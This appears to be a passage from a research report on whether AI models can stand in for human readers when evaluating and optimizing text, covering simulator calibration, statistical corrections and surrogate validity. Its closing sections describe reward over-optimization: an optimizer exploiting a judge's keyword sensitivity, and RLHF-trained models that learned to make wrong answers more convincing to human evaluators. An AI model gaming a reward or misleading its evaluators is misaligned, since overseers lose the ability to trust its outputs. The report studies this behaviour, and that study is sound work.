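Chance alone produces some calibration error, so a simulator's score is easier to judge when compared with the error between two groups of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They split 451 people into three groups, had each group play the customer in the same 165 τ-Bench tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. They sorted tasks by the average success rate across all the simulators, so one model's lucky runs had little effect on the sorting.

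The calibration error was 8.1 points between groups of people and ranged from 9.6 to 22.0 points for the 16 simulators in the main results table. GPT-4o had the lowest error. It was 1.5 points above the human figure, which is within the variation between the three human groups, so by this measure, replacing people with GPT-4o was hardly worse than replacing them with other people. The smaller study's error of 15.1 points doesn't contradict this, because that study used a different agent, different tasks and a different way of sorting them.

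Even so, GPT-4o didn't behave like a customer. Only 1 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of messages from people, and it used polite phrases about three times as often. In one task, a person identified himself with just a name, "Daiki Johnson", and a zip code. GPT-4o put the same facts into full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Most general-purpose simulators overstated the agent's success rate, which was 63.6 percent with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

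Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The model became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. More capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators.

The program may also score tasks incorrectly. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program counted as failures. Both studies use the same program to score conversations with people and with simulators, which keeps the comparison fair. But even if a simulator gets the same scores as people, the scores may not reflect whether the people got what they wanted.

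### Exam questions answered with a chatbot

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared simulated and real users on a task closer to a comprehension test. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark. The study collected answers to each question from a model alone, from people alone, and from people who could chat with the model before answering. The models were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

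Using a chatbot helped people. When they answered alone and then again with the chatbot, they corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama.

People using GPT-4o sometimes gave wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36 percent of the more than 300 such conversations. People had usually asked a related question rather than copying the original, and they often left out necessary information.

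The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user, using an existing prompt, a prompt they wrote, and a version of the model trained on the real conversations from 60 percent of the questions. The table shows how well each method predicted people's accuracy on the remaining questions, with the model's own accuracy as a simple baseline. Errors are in percentage points.

| Method of prediction | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error | Correlation, Llama | Average error |
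|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's accuracy alone | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user, existing prompt | 0.50 | 18 | 0.43 | 22 |
| Simulated user, new prompt | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user, trained on conversations | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

The prompted simulators were no better overall than asking the model the question directly, and for Llama they were worse. Before training, the simulator with the new prompt rarely reproduced people's mistakes and predicted perfect accuracy on far too many questions. Training on human data helped, although for Llama, 124 questions are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.65 from one of 0.61. The test questions came from the same five subject sets as the training questions, and the same pool of people answered both, so a developer with a new kind of text would probably have to collect new human data.

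### Matching the order or the level is not enough

A simulator can rank conditions in nearly the right order but get the size of every difference wrong. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to replicate an earlier study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The earlier study reported how often people relied on the AI across five topics and three levels of expressed confidence.

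The simulated users partly reproduced the order of these 15 rates, with a rank correlation of up to 0.88. But people rely far more on confident answers than on hesitant ones, so even a rule that uses only the average rate for each confidence level reaches 0.94, though it has an advantage because it was fitted to the same human data.

The simulated users did not reproduce how often people relied on the AI, and even the best of them was off by 22.5 points on average. They also got the differences between subjects wrong by at least 8.3 points, while assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that two human samples would differ by 3.5 points, but this is approximate because the original choices of individual participants weren't available. The simulated users were models with at most 72 billion parameters, so frontier models might do better.

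When simulated readers are used to test an optimized text, matching the difference in people's scores between two texts matters more than matching the scores themselves. A reader model that scores 20 points higher than people on both the plain summary and the optimized notes still gives the right gain. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares users in real ChatGPT conversations with recent models playing the user, and shows that a model can be further from real users on average but closer on the difference. Among real users who replied, 20.5 percent pushed back after the assistant had challenged their view, and 8.2 percent did so after it had agreed with them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed back more on average, at 33.8 and 25.6 percent, but its difference of 8.2 points was much closer to the real 12.3.

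Luna, the simulated user, mostly disputed false claims. When the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken view, Luna objected 58 percent of the time, even though it was supposed to hold that view. Real users objected 12 percent of the time. These percentages are rough because a model judge labeled the objections and nobody randomized the assistant's responses. But the pattern fits a simulator that uses knowledge its character doesn't have.

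### From conversations to fixed texts

Most of these studies concern conversations, and simulating the reader of a fixed text, such as study notes, may be easier or harder. It may be easier because the reader can't change the text, whereas a simulated customer who gives an order number too early in a chat can change what the agent does next.

Simulating a law student may be harder than simulating a customer in τ-Bench. The τ-Bench instructions tell the customer everything needed, and the test is whether the agent completes the job. A simulated student has to miss the questions that a real student would miss after reading the notes, and for the same reasons, so the model has to ignore what it already knows about patent law and forget details from earlier pages. Luna's corrections of its own character suggest that this is difficult.

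People aren't easy to predict even in tasks without conversation. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT's clicks with those of 3,431 participants in 12 studies, who had looked at a still image of a website, app or diagram and clicked where they would go first. The distribution of GPT's clicks differed significantly from that of people's clicks in 53 percent of the tasks. The researchers have ties to a company that sells tools for research with real users, so they have an interest in this result. Predicting a click is also different from predicting what someone has understood.

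Simulated people may also be too similar to each other. *The Average Patient* (2026) finds that simulated psychiatric patients vary less than real respondents, even with different prompts, published personas, larger models or added reasoning. If simulated readers also vary too little, they could give the right average but miss a group of people for whom the text fails.

### How to report disagreement between models and people

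These results suggest that a developer who tests optimized notes on both models and people should report the model gain, the human gain, and the difference between them for each question. Both groups should get the same questions and the same texts, including the plain summary used for comparison. Otherwise, a difference between models and people may only reflect a difference between the questions they got. Any statistical correction of the model's scores would also need these paired results.

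The report should give separate results for easy and hard questions and for each group of readers. The developer should sort the questions using results that aren't part of the comparison, such as the scores of a few people who read the plain summary in a pilot. Sorting by the model's scores in the main test would repeat the problem with the τ-Bench tasks that failed five times. The developer should also choose the reader groups in advance, because searching through many groups will reveal a large disagreement in at least one.

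The example table below uses invented figures for the notes on the court ruling. Gains are in percentage points relative to the plain summary. The developer tested two equal-sized samples of people. The human gains come from the first, and the last column shows how the second sample's gain differed from the first's.

| Questions | Readers | Model gain | Human gain | Model minus human | Second human sample minus first |
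|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Native speakers | 2 | 9 | −7 | −3 |
| Easier | Second-language readers | 2 | 8 | −6 | +4 |
| Harder | Native speakers | 14 | 5 | +9 | +4 |
| Harder | Second-language readers | 14 | −4 | +18 | −5 |
| Average with signs | | 8 | 4.5 | +3.5 | 0 |
| Average size | | | | 10 | 4 |

The model's estimates of the human gain are off by an average of 10 points, while the two samples of people differ by an average of 4. The model underestimates how much the notes help with easier questions and greatly overestimates how much they help with harder ones. These errors partly cancel, so the averages alone show an overestimate of only 3.5 points. Second-language readers lose 4 points on the harder questions in the first sample and 9 in the second, so this loss is unlikely to be due to chance. A full report would add a confidence interval to each figure.

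A developer who has several versions of the notes should also report whether models and people rank them in the same order. Suppose the model ranks five versions A, B, C, D, E, and people rank them C, A, B, E, D. The rank correlation is 0.6, which could easily be chance with only five versions. It is more useful to report how much less people gain from the model's top choice than from their own. If they gain 7 points from C and 5 from A, the difference is 2 points. Comparing the rankings from the two human samples shows how much agreement was possible, and ranking the versions by a simple rule, such as preferring the shorter one, shows how much of that agreement could be reached without a model.

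Finally, the report should include questions on which the model's accuracy rose and people's fell, with the relevant part of the text. The developer can pick the worst cases from the first sample and keep those that recur in the second. For example, one question might be whether a patent holder can claim damages based on the price of a whole phone. The optimized notes contain only the phrase "apportionment applies", while the plain summary explains that damages must reflect the value of the patented part. With the optimized notes, the model's accuracy rises from 55 to 95 percent, but second-language readers' accuracy falls from 48 to 36 percent. An editor can then put the explanation back and test the question again.

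## What human tests cost and how far model scores reduce the cost

A developer needs results from people to find out where models and people disagree, and collecting those results costs money. The table compares the main studies discussed so far, including three that tested no people.

| Study | Human readers | Human judgments | Outcome | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, math solutions | 75 contractors | 15,983 | Telling right solutions from wrong in 45 seconds | The time limit mixes length with clarity |
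| Khan and colleagues, debates | 21 selected judges | 953 | Choosing the right answer | No matched human test without argument selection |
| Guidroz and colleagues, simplified text | 4,813 adults | 49,582 | Comprehension questions | Few texts, and some correct options echo the rewrite |
| Guo and colleagues, medical summaries | 150 adults | 3 questions per summary, plus ratings and recall | Comprehension | The human-written summaries were shorter |
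| Pal and colleagues, reasoning traces | 15 researchers | At most 300 rated traces | Ratings | Only four configurations |
| Bhambri and colleagues, reasoning traces | 100 adults | 3,000 ratings | Ratings | Kinds of trace differ in length |
| Zhu and colleagues, compressed text | Students, number not stated | 30 different questions | Comprehension questions | No readable summary of equal length |
| Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers | About 340 adults | About 1,360 conversations | Whether the agent completed the task | The same runs sorted and scored the tasks |
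| Roytburg and colleagues, weak readers | None | None | Weak models' accuracy | No human results |
| Clark and colleagues; Cekini and colleagues, AI prose | None | None | Text features; predicted reading time | Difficulty inferred, not measured |

A large number of judgments doesn't make up for measuring the wrong outcome.

### Participant time

The cost of participants is their time multiplied by their hourly pay. The estimates below assume $15 an hour, a round figure for illustration, not a market rate. The 45 seconds is the actual time limit in the math test, and the other times are assumptions.

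| Study | Time | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions | 15,983 judgments × 45 seconds | 200 | $3,000 |
| Debates | 953 verdicts × 10 minutes | 159 | $2,400 |
| Simplified text | 4,813 people × 12 minutes | 963 | $14,400 |
| Rated traces (Bhambri and colleagues) | 100 people × 15 minutes | 25 | $375 |
| Simulated customers | 1,360 conversations × 8 minutes | 181 | $2,700 |

These amounts leave out recruitment fees, staff time and the work of writing questions. Specialist readers such as doctors or lawyers would cost several times as much per hour. Still, participant pay alone rarely explains why a study lacks an important control. Google's trial had six groups of about 800 people each, but no group that was given no text. Adding one would have cost about $2,400 in participant pay, for 800 people working 12 minutes each at $15 an hour.

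### Correcting model scores with a small human sample

A developer with model scores for thousands of texts and human results for a few hundred can combine them. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the human results to correct the model's average error, to get a more precise estimate than the human results alone would give.

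Suppose the company from the earlier examples now produces study notes for thousands of court rulings. It wants to know how much the notes help people, on average, compared with plain summaries.

1. The reader model takes a quiz on each of 3,000 rulings, once with the notes and once with the plain summary. Its average gain is 12 points.
2. The company picks another 300 rulings at random from the same collection and tests both the model and people on them. The model gains 11 points and people gain 3, so the model overstates the human gain by 8 points.
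3. The company subtracts this error from the model's average on the large set. The corrected estimate is 12 − 8, or 4 points.

The human results alone gave an estimate of 3 points. The corrected figure is higher because notes raised the model's score by a point less on the 300 rulings than on the 3,000, so notes may also have helped people less than usual on those 300.

Adding the full point makes sense only if human gains closely follow model gains. A weight, λ, controls how much of the difference to add:

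estimate = human average + λ × (model average on the 3,000 − model average on the 300)

This gives 4 points when λ is 1, as before, and the human average of 3 when λ is 0. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) prove in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the model's scores are badly biased.

The best weight depends on the correlation r between the model's gains and the human gains across rulings. Let σₕ and σₘ be the standard deviations of the human and model gains, and n the number of rulings that people read. If the company has so many model scores that their average is almost exact, the variance of the estimate is:

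(σₕ² − 2λrσₕσₘ + λ²σₘ²) / n

This variance is lowest when λ is rσₕ/σₘ, and it then equals σₕ²(1 − r²)/n. Human results alone have a variance of σₕ²/n, so the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − r². The company can therefore reach the same precision with n(1 − r²) human-tested rulings instead of n. The table assumes ample model scores, and its last column also assumes that σₕ and σₘ are equal.

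| Correlation r | Human sample saved with the best weight | Variance with λ = 1, relative to human results alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.20 |

When model scores and human results have a correlation of 0.3, applying the full correction makes the estimate less precise than using human data alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the model scores, and reports that the result is essentially never worse than the human-only estimate.

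### Why the real saving is smaller

The percentages in the table are best cases. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when people read n items and the model scores N more, variance falls by a fraction r² × N/(n + N). If the model scores as many additional rulings as people read, the reduction is half as large as in the best case.

The correlation should also be measured between gains from the notes, not between scores. Scores could have a correlation of 0.8 just because models and people both do well on easy rulings and badly on hard ones, even if the notes help them on different rulings. Chen and colleagues point out that the two correlations can differ substantially in either direction.

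Differences between individual readers limit the saving further. Suppose the true human gain varies from ruling to ruling with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). If six people read each version and individual scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, chance adds a variance of 2 × 18²/6, or 108, to each measured gain. Even a model that predicted every true gain exactly could explain only 100/208 of the variation in the measured gains, so it could reduce the human sample by at most 48 percent. With two people per version, the limit is 24 percent.

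Model scores can also be expensive if someone has to write the quiz questions. Suppose each ruling in a human test costs $60 to pay 12 people for 20 minutes each, plus $30 for writing the questions. A human-only test on 400 rulings then costs $36,000. With a correlation of 0.5 and 3,000 more rulings scored only by a model, about 310 human-tested rulings give the same precision, which saves $8,100. But writing questions for the other 3,000 rulings would cost $90,000. The method saves money only if the additional scores need almost no manual work, such as when a model writes all the questions. People would then have to answer model-written questions on the rulings they read, too.

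### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the human-tested items are a random sample of the artifacts the model scored. Suppose the model overstates the human gain by 4 points on short rulings and by 12 on long ones, and the collection contains equal numbers of each. The average error is 8 points. If the model's average estimate is 12 points, a company that tests people only on short rulings, because they take less time, will subtract 4 and report a gain of 8 points when the true gain is 4. Testing more short rulings would make the company's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

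The correction must also be measured on the same set of texts it is applied to. A correction measured on last month's notes doesn't apply to notes from a newly trained writer, because the model's scores for those notes may contain different errors. The company also can't use the same human results both to adjust the reader model and to measure its error, because the error would look too small.

The correction also can't improve the human measurement itself. If people rated the notes instead of taking a quiz, the company will get only a more precise estimate of the average rating.

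With few human results, the reported uncertainty can be too small. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard significance test was unreliable for small human samples, partly because it estimated the model's usefulness from the same few items. They offer an alternative, a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of the differences at random to estimate how large an effect chance can produce. However, this test assumes that the differences are symmetric around their average.

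### Savings measured in practice

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six collections of machine translations with human quality scores. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores, estimated the difference between two translation systems, and compared the estimate with the result from all the scores. When they used only scores from GEMBA, which is based on a language model, the 95 percent intervals contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time. When they corrected the GEMBA scores with human scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

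The systems should also translate the same passages. Using different passages for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11 to 167 percent, depending on the collection. For study notes, this means testing the optimized notes and the plain summaries on the same rulings.

A simpler method may give most of the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorts items into ten bands by model score and has people judge the same proportion of each band. It then averages the human results, weighting each band by its size. The model's scores affect which items people see but are not used in the estimate. In the main comparisons, adding the best fixed correction reduced the remaining squared error by only 1.00 to 5.27 percent, because the bands had already used most of the information in the scores.

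Researchers disagree about whether to collect more human judgments for some items than for others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends more human ratings for the kinds of items where model ratings predict human ratings poorly. Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling brought large gains in some datasets but larger errors in others, where the model's scores suggested little uncertainty although people's judgments varied. Using a pilot to learn where people's judgments vary also had mixed results. On one dataset, it improved the estimates for 17 of 19 systems, but the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. On the other datasets, it helped in one of eight comparisons.

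Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with equal proportions from each band. They also found that more precise estimates for individual systems don't always make it easier to pick the best system, so a company choosing between methods should check how often its procedure picks the right one.

These studies used quality ratings, preferences and judgments about whether evidence supports an answer. None measured how much a reader model reduces the need for comprehension testing, so r is unknown for human gains in comprehension.

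### When a model may replace an annotator

Some developers want to stop collecting human judgments altogether. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, the people who label or rate items. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. Suppose the model agrees with the others at least as well as one annotator, Anna, does on 80 percent of items, and Anna agrees with them at least as well as the model does on 85 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because ties count for both. Since model labels are cheaper, the test allows the model to be worse by 10 percentage points for crowd workers and 20 for experts. With an allowance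 of 10 points, the model needs more than 75 percent to beat Anna, and a significance test checks whether its lead over that threshold could be chance. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators this way.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on a set of chatbot conversations or a set of summaries. Two passed on smaller samples of the summaries once the prompt included four examples. When each quality of a summary was considered separately, most models could replace human raters for coherence and relevance, but not for fluency or consistency with the source.

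Newer models still often fail the test. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the test that doesn't require the same annotators to label every item. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt, but none passed on judgments of persuasiveness.

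If a model passes, its labels can replace those of another annotator from the same pool, for the same task and similar items, but passing doesn't show that the labels are useful. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random answers can pass when people barely agree, so they recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can also pass while contradicting a small group of annotators, such as the second-language readers whom a developer may most want to help.

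A pass also doesn't justify replacing readers with a model in a comprehension test, because the test measures readers' mistakes. Suppose a large class of students answers 60 percent of four-option questions correctly, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Two students give the same answer on 0.6² + 3 × (0.4/3)², or 41 percent, of the questions. A model that answers everything correctly matches a student on 60 percent, more than a typical classmate does, so it would pass easily. But it scores 100 percent with every version of the notes, so its scores can't show which version helps students.

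### Testing in stages

Models can reduce the number of methods that need a full human trial, even if they can't replace human readers. Maiorano (2026), in *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, proposes simulated users as an early check before expensive studies and says they don't replace them. The evidence that such checks work is weak. Maiorano compared the problems that simulated users mentioned with complaints in app reviews, support messages and software issue reports, but had no data on whether real people completed the tasks.

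Suppose the company has 12 methods of writing study notes, and each participant needs 40 minutes to read one text and take the quiz. If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, detecting a 4-point gain with 80 percent power requires about 320 people per version. The company could test in three stages, again paying participants $15 an hour.

| Stage | What the company tests | People | Hours | Pay |
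|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model screens | 12 methods | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Pilot | 4 accepted methods, 2 random rejected ones, plain summary | 7 × 60 = 420 | 280 | $4,200 |
| Main trial | 2 best methods, plain summary | 3 × 320 = 960 | 640 | $9,600 |
| All three stages | | 1,380 | 920 | $13,800 |
| Full trial without stages | 12 methods, plain summary | 13 × 320 = 4,160 | 2,773 | $41,600 |

The pilot should also reveal confusing instructions and questions that everyone gets right, but it is too small to show which methods work. With 60 people per group, a gain has a standard error of 18 × √(2/60), or 3.3 points. A method that adds 4 points would appear to lower scores about 11 percent of the time, and a method with no effect would appear to raise them half the time. The main trial should recruit new people and report their results separately, because the pilot's two best methods probably got part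 of their lead by luck.

The main objection to screening with models is that it may discard text that helps people but not models. A definition of "apportionment", for example, may help students without raising a model's score. The safest approach is to screen for faults that would harm any reader, such as false statements or missing facts. Requiring a large gain in the model's score is riskier.

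The company needs to run human tests on a random share of the rejected items to find out whether the screens discard anything that helps people. The choice should be random because employees would probably pick the items that look most promising. Testing two of the eight rejected methods is a weak check, because if only one of the eight helps people, the pilot has a one in four chance of including it.

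Sampling individual texts gives a better check. Suppose 250 of 1,000 sets of notes pass the screens and 750 fail. The company tests a random 100 of the sets that passed and a random 75 of those that failed. People gain 5 points from the notes that passed and 2 from those that failed, so the average over the whole collection is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2, or 2.75 points. Averaging the 175 tested sets without weights would give 3.7, because notes that passed make up more than half of the sample but only a quarter of the collection.

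In this example the screens seem to favor notes that help people, but confirming a 3-point difference between the two gains would take about 1,130 people in each of four groups (optimized notes and plain summaries, for accepted and rejected rulings). A company that can't afford to test that many people at once can add a few random rejected texts to every human test and combine the results over time, as long as the screens and the writing method stay the same. If the rejected notes help people as much as the accepted ones, the company should stop using the screens.

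## Evidence needed before a model score becomes a reward

A mistake in a model's score does more harm when the score is a reward than when it is a measurement. If the company only uses the reader model to estimate how good its study notes are, a faulty score gives it a wrong estimate but doesn't change the notes. If the score is the reward, training changes the notes to raise it. This may make the notes clearer, or it may add patterns that help the model and confuse students.

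Training also tends to move the writer toward texts that a model judge scores wrongly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system whose judge was sensitive to certain keywords. The optimizer began to imitate that wording without being told about the weakness, because this raised the score more easily than improving the work did. A judge can therefore be right about nearly all ordinary texts and still be a poor reward.

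The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines over-optimization as the true objective first improving and then getting worse while training raises a stand-in for it. This differs from overfitting, where a system does well on familiar questions and badly on new ones, because an over-optimized system has become better at raising the stand-in. Over-optimized notes could therefore help the reader model on a new quiz, and only a test with people would show that the notes had become worse for human readers.

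### What medicine requires of a surrogate

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure a marker instead of survival. In 1989, Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate, which *Informed decision-making* quotes. A marker is a surrogate only if a test of whether a treatment changes the marker is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* lists the four criteria that follow, and each has an equivalent for optimized text.

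| Criterion | For a drug | For study notes |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the outcome | The drug changes survival | The optimization changes what students understand |
| The treatment affects the marker | The drug changes the marker | The optimization changes the reader model's score |
| The outcome depends on the marker | Patients with a better marker live longer | Students understand notes with higher model scores better |
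| The marker accounts for the treatment's whole effect | Among patients with the same marker, treated and untreated ones live equally long | Among notes with the same model score, students understand optimized and ordinary ones equally well |

A correlation between marker and outcome meets only the third of Prentice's criteria. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the fourth a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Even meeting all the criteria doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). In that paradox, a treatment improves a marker that goes along with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse.

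The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987 and tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats could prevent sudden death in people who had frequent extra beats after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes a part of the trial in which 1,498 patients received flecainide, encainide or a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but death rates were higher than with the placebo, and the researchers stopped using them after an interim analysis in 1989. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second phase with another drug ended in 1992, also because of higher death rates.

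A high model score may be a good sign in notes that someone happened to write well, but not in notes that training has pushed toward a high score. Having few extra heartbeats was likewise a good sign in a patient whose heart was naturally steady, but not in one whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug.

Evidence that a surrogate failed also applies only to the treatments and patients researchers tested. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the trial's result to other drugs and heart conditions without relevant data. Similarly, a reader model that fails as a reward for legal notes might still work for recipes, and one that works for refining a prompt might fail in reinforcement learning.

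### Agreement across texts and across methods

Using a model score as a reward requires evidence that optimization methods that raise the score more also raise people's comprehension scores more. Showing that people better understand texts with higher model scores does not establish this. Medical statisticians make the same distinction when they evaluate a marker. They test whether patients with a better marker live longer, and separately whether treatments that improve the marker more also extend life more. The second test requires results from many trials.

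*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this distinction to AI products and proves that the two kinds of agreement are independent. A marker can explain a treatment's whole effect within every trial and still not help predict which treatments work, and the reverse can also happen.

Agreement across methods is hard to measure because both gains contain chance error, which hides a real relationship:

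observed r² = true r² × reliability of model gains × reliability of human gains

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between methods. In one of Schultzberg's examples, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 reduce a true r² of 0.6 to an observed r² of 0.24. Researchers who know the size of the chance error can correct for it, but they still need many methods. Schultzberg simulated a rule, based on past product changes, for releasing new ones without a human trial. The rule was meant to keep wrong releases below 5 percent, but it exceeded that limit in 20 percent of simulations with 100 past changes and in 6 percent with 400.

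Developers of study notes are unlikely to have human results for 100 methods. Agrawal and Carpuat's test of nine simplification systems comes closest among the studies discussed so far, but SARI, the score that ranked the systems well, doesn't use a reader model.

Precise measurement can't make up for a weak relationship between a score and the outcome it is meant to predict. Schultzberg also analyzed 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, where a model had rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in the rating explained about 2 percent of the variation in effects on clicks, although both were measured fairly precisely. This isn't surprising, since making a headline clear is a different goal from making it tempting, but the precision of the ratings would not have revealed the weak relationship.

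### How a correlated score can lead to worse notes

In a hypothetical example, versions of the notes on the patent ruling vary in organization and compression. Better organization helps the model and students equally. Compression helps the model, which can find everything in a shorter text, but hurts students, who need the explanations it removes.

model score = 60 + 6 × organization + 4 × compression

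student score = 55 + 6 × organization − 4 × compression

Across ordinary versions, organization and compression both average 0, have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and are uncorrelated. Each score then has a variance of 6² × 1² + 4² × 0.5² = 40, and the covariance between the two scores is 36 − 4 = 32. Their correlation is 32/40 = 0.8, which looks like good evidence that the model can stand in for students.

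Now the company trains its writing program on the model's score. Organization improves early, but improving it further soon adds little to the score, so more training mostly adds compression. The last column shows what the company would expect based on how the scores are related in ordinary notes.

| Training | Organization | Compression | Model score | Student score | Expected student score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
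| None | 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Light | 1 | 0.5 | 68 | 59 | 61 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.5 | 72 | 55 | 65 |
| Heavy | 1 | 3 | 78 | 49 | 69 |

Light training raises students' scores by 4 points, but heavy training lowers them to 6 points below the level with no training, even as the model's score keeps rising. The notes also fail Prentice's fourth criterion, because ordinary notes with a model score of 72 would average about 65 with students, while notes written after training with the same model score average 55.

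A larger sample of ordinary notes would not have revealed the problem, because heavy training moves compression six standard deviations above the average, and almost no ordinary notes are that compressed.

In this example, the score works well for choosing among ordinary notes but badly as a reward, because selection stays within the range of ordinary notes and heavy training doesn't. If the company wrote 30 ordinary versions and picked the one with the highest model score, that version would score about 73 with the model and 65 with students, assuming that both features are normally distributed and the scores contain no chance error.

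### Human approval can be over-optimized too

Using human approval as the reward instead of the model's score doesn't remove the risk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers with higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

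Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. They sampled 250 questions for each task, didn't tell evaluators which model had written an answer, and never gave anyone the same question twice.

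The reward for programs depended on whether they passed two simple tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs that way. The passage task had two rewards, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. All figures below are percentages except the increase in approval, which is in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
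|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After training, people approved more answers, but the answers were correct hardly more often. With the first reward, evaluators judged answers less accurately than a coin toss would. They used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they weren't putting in less effort.

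The programming reward is an especially useful warning because it passed the usual check, which is whether a reward agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

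In a follow-up study, researchers repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model that could read the whole passage, and gave the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original study. They conclude that the missing text caused the problem. But when they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't show the decline seen in the original setup. The change of model or prompt may explain part of the difference. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't test people.

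Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that training software commonly cuts inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are weak evidence that well-built training has the same effect. For study notes, the dispute suggests giving any judge the court ruling as well as the notes, because a judge that sees only the notes can't tell a correct summary from a plausible invention.

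### Current evidence on model judges as rewards

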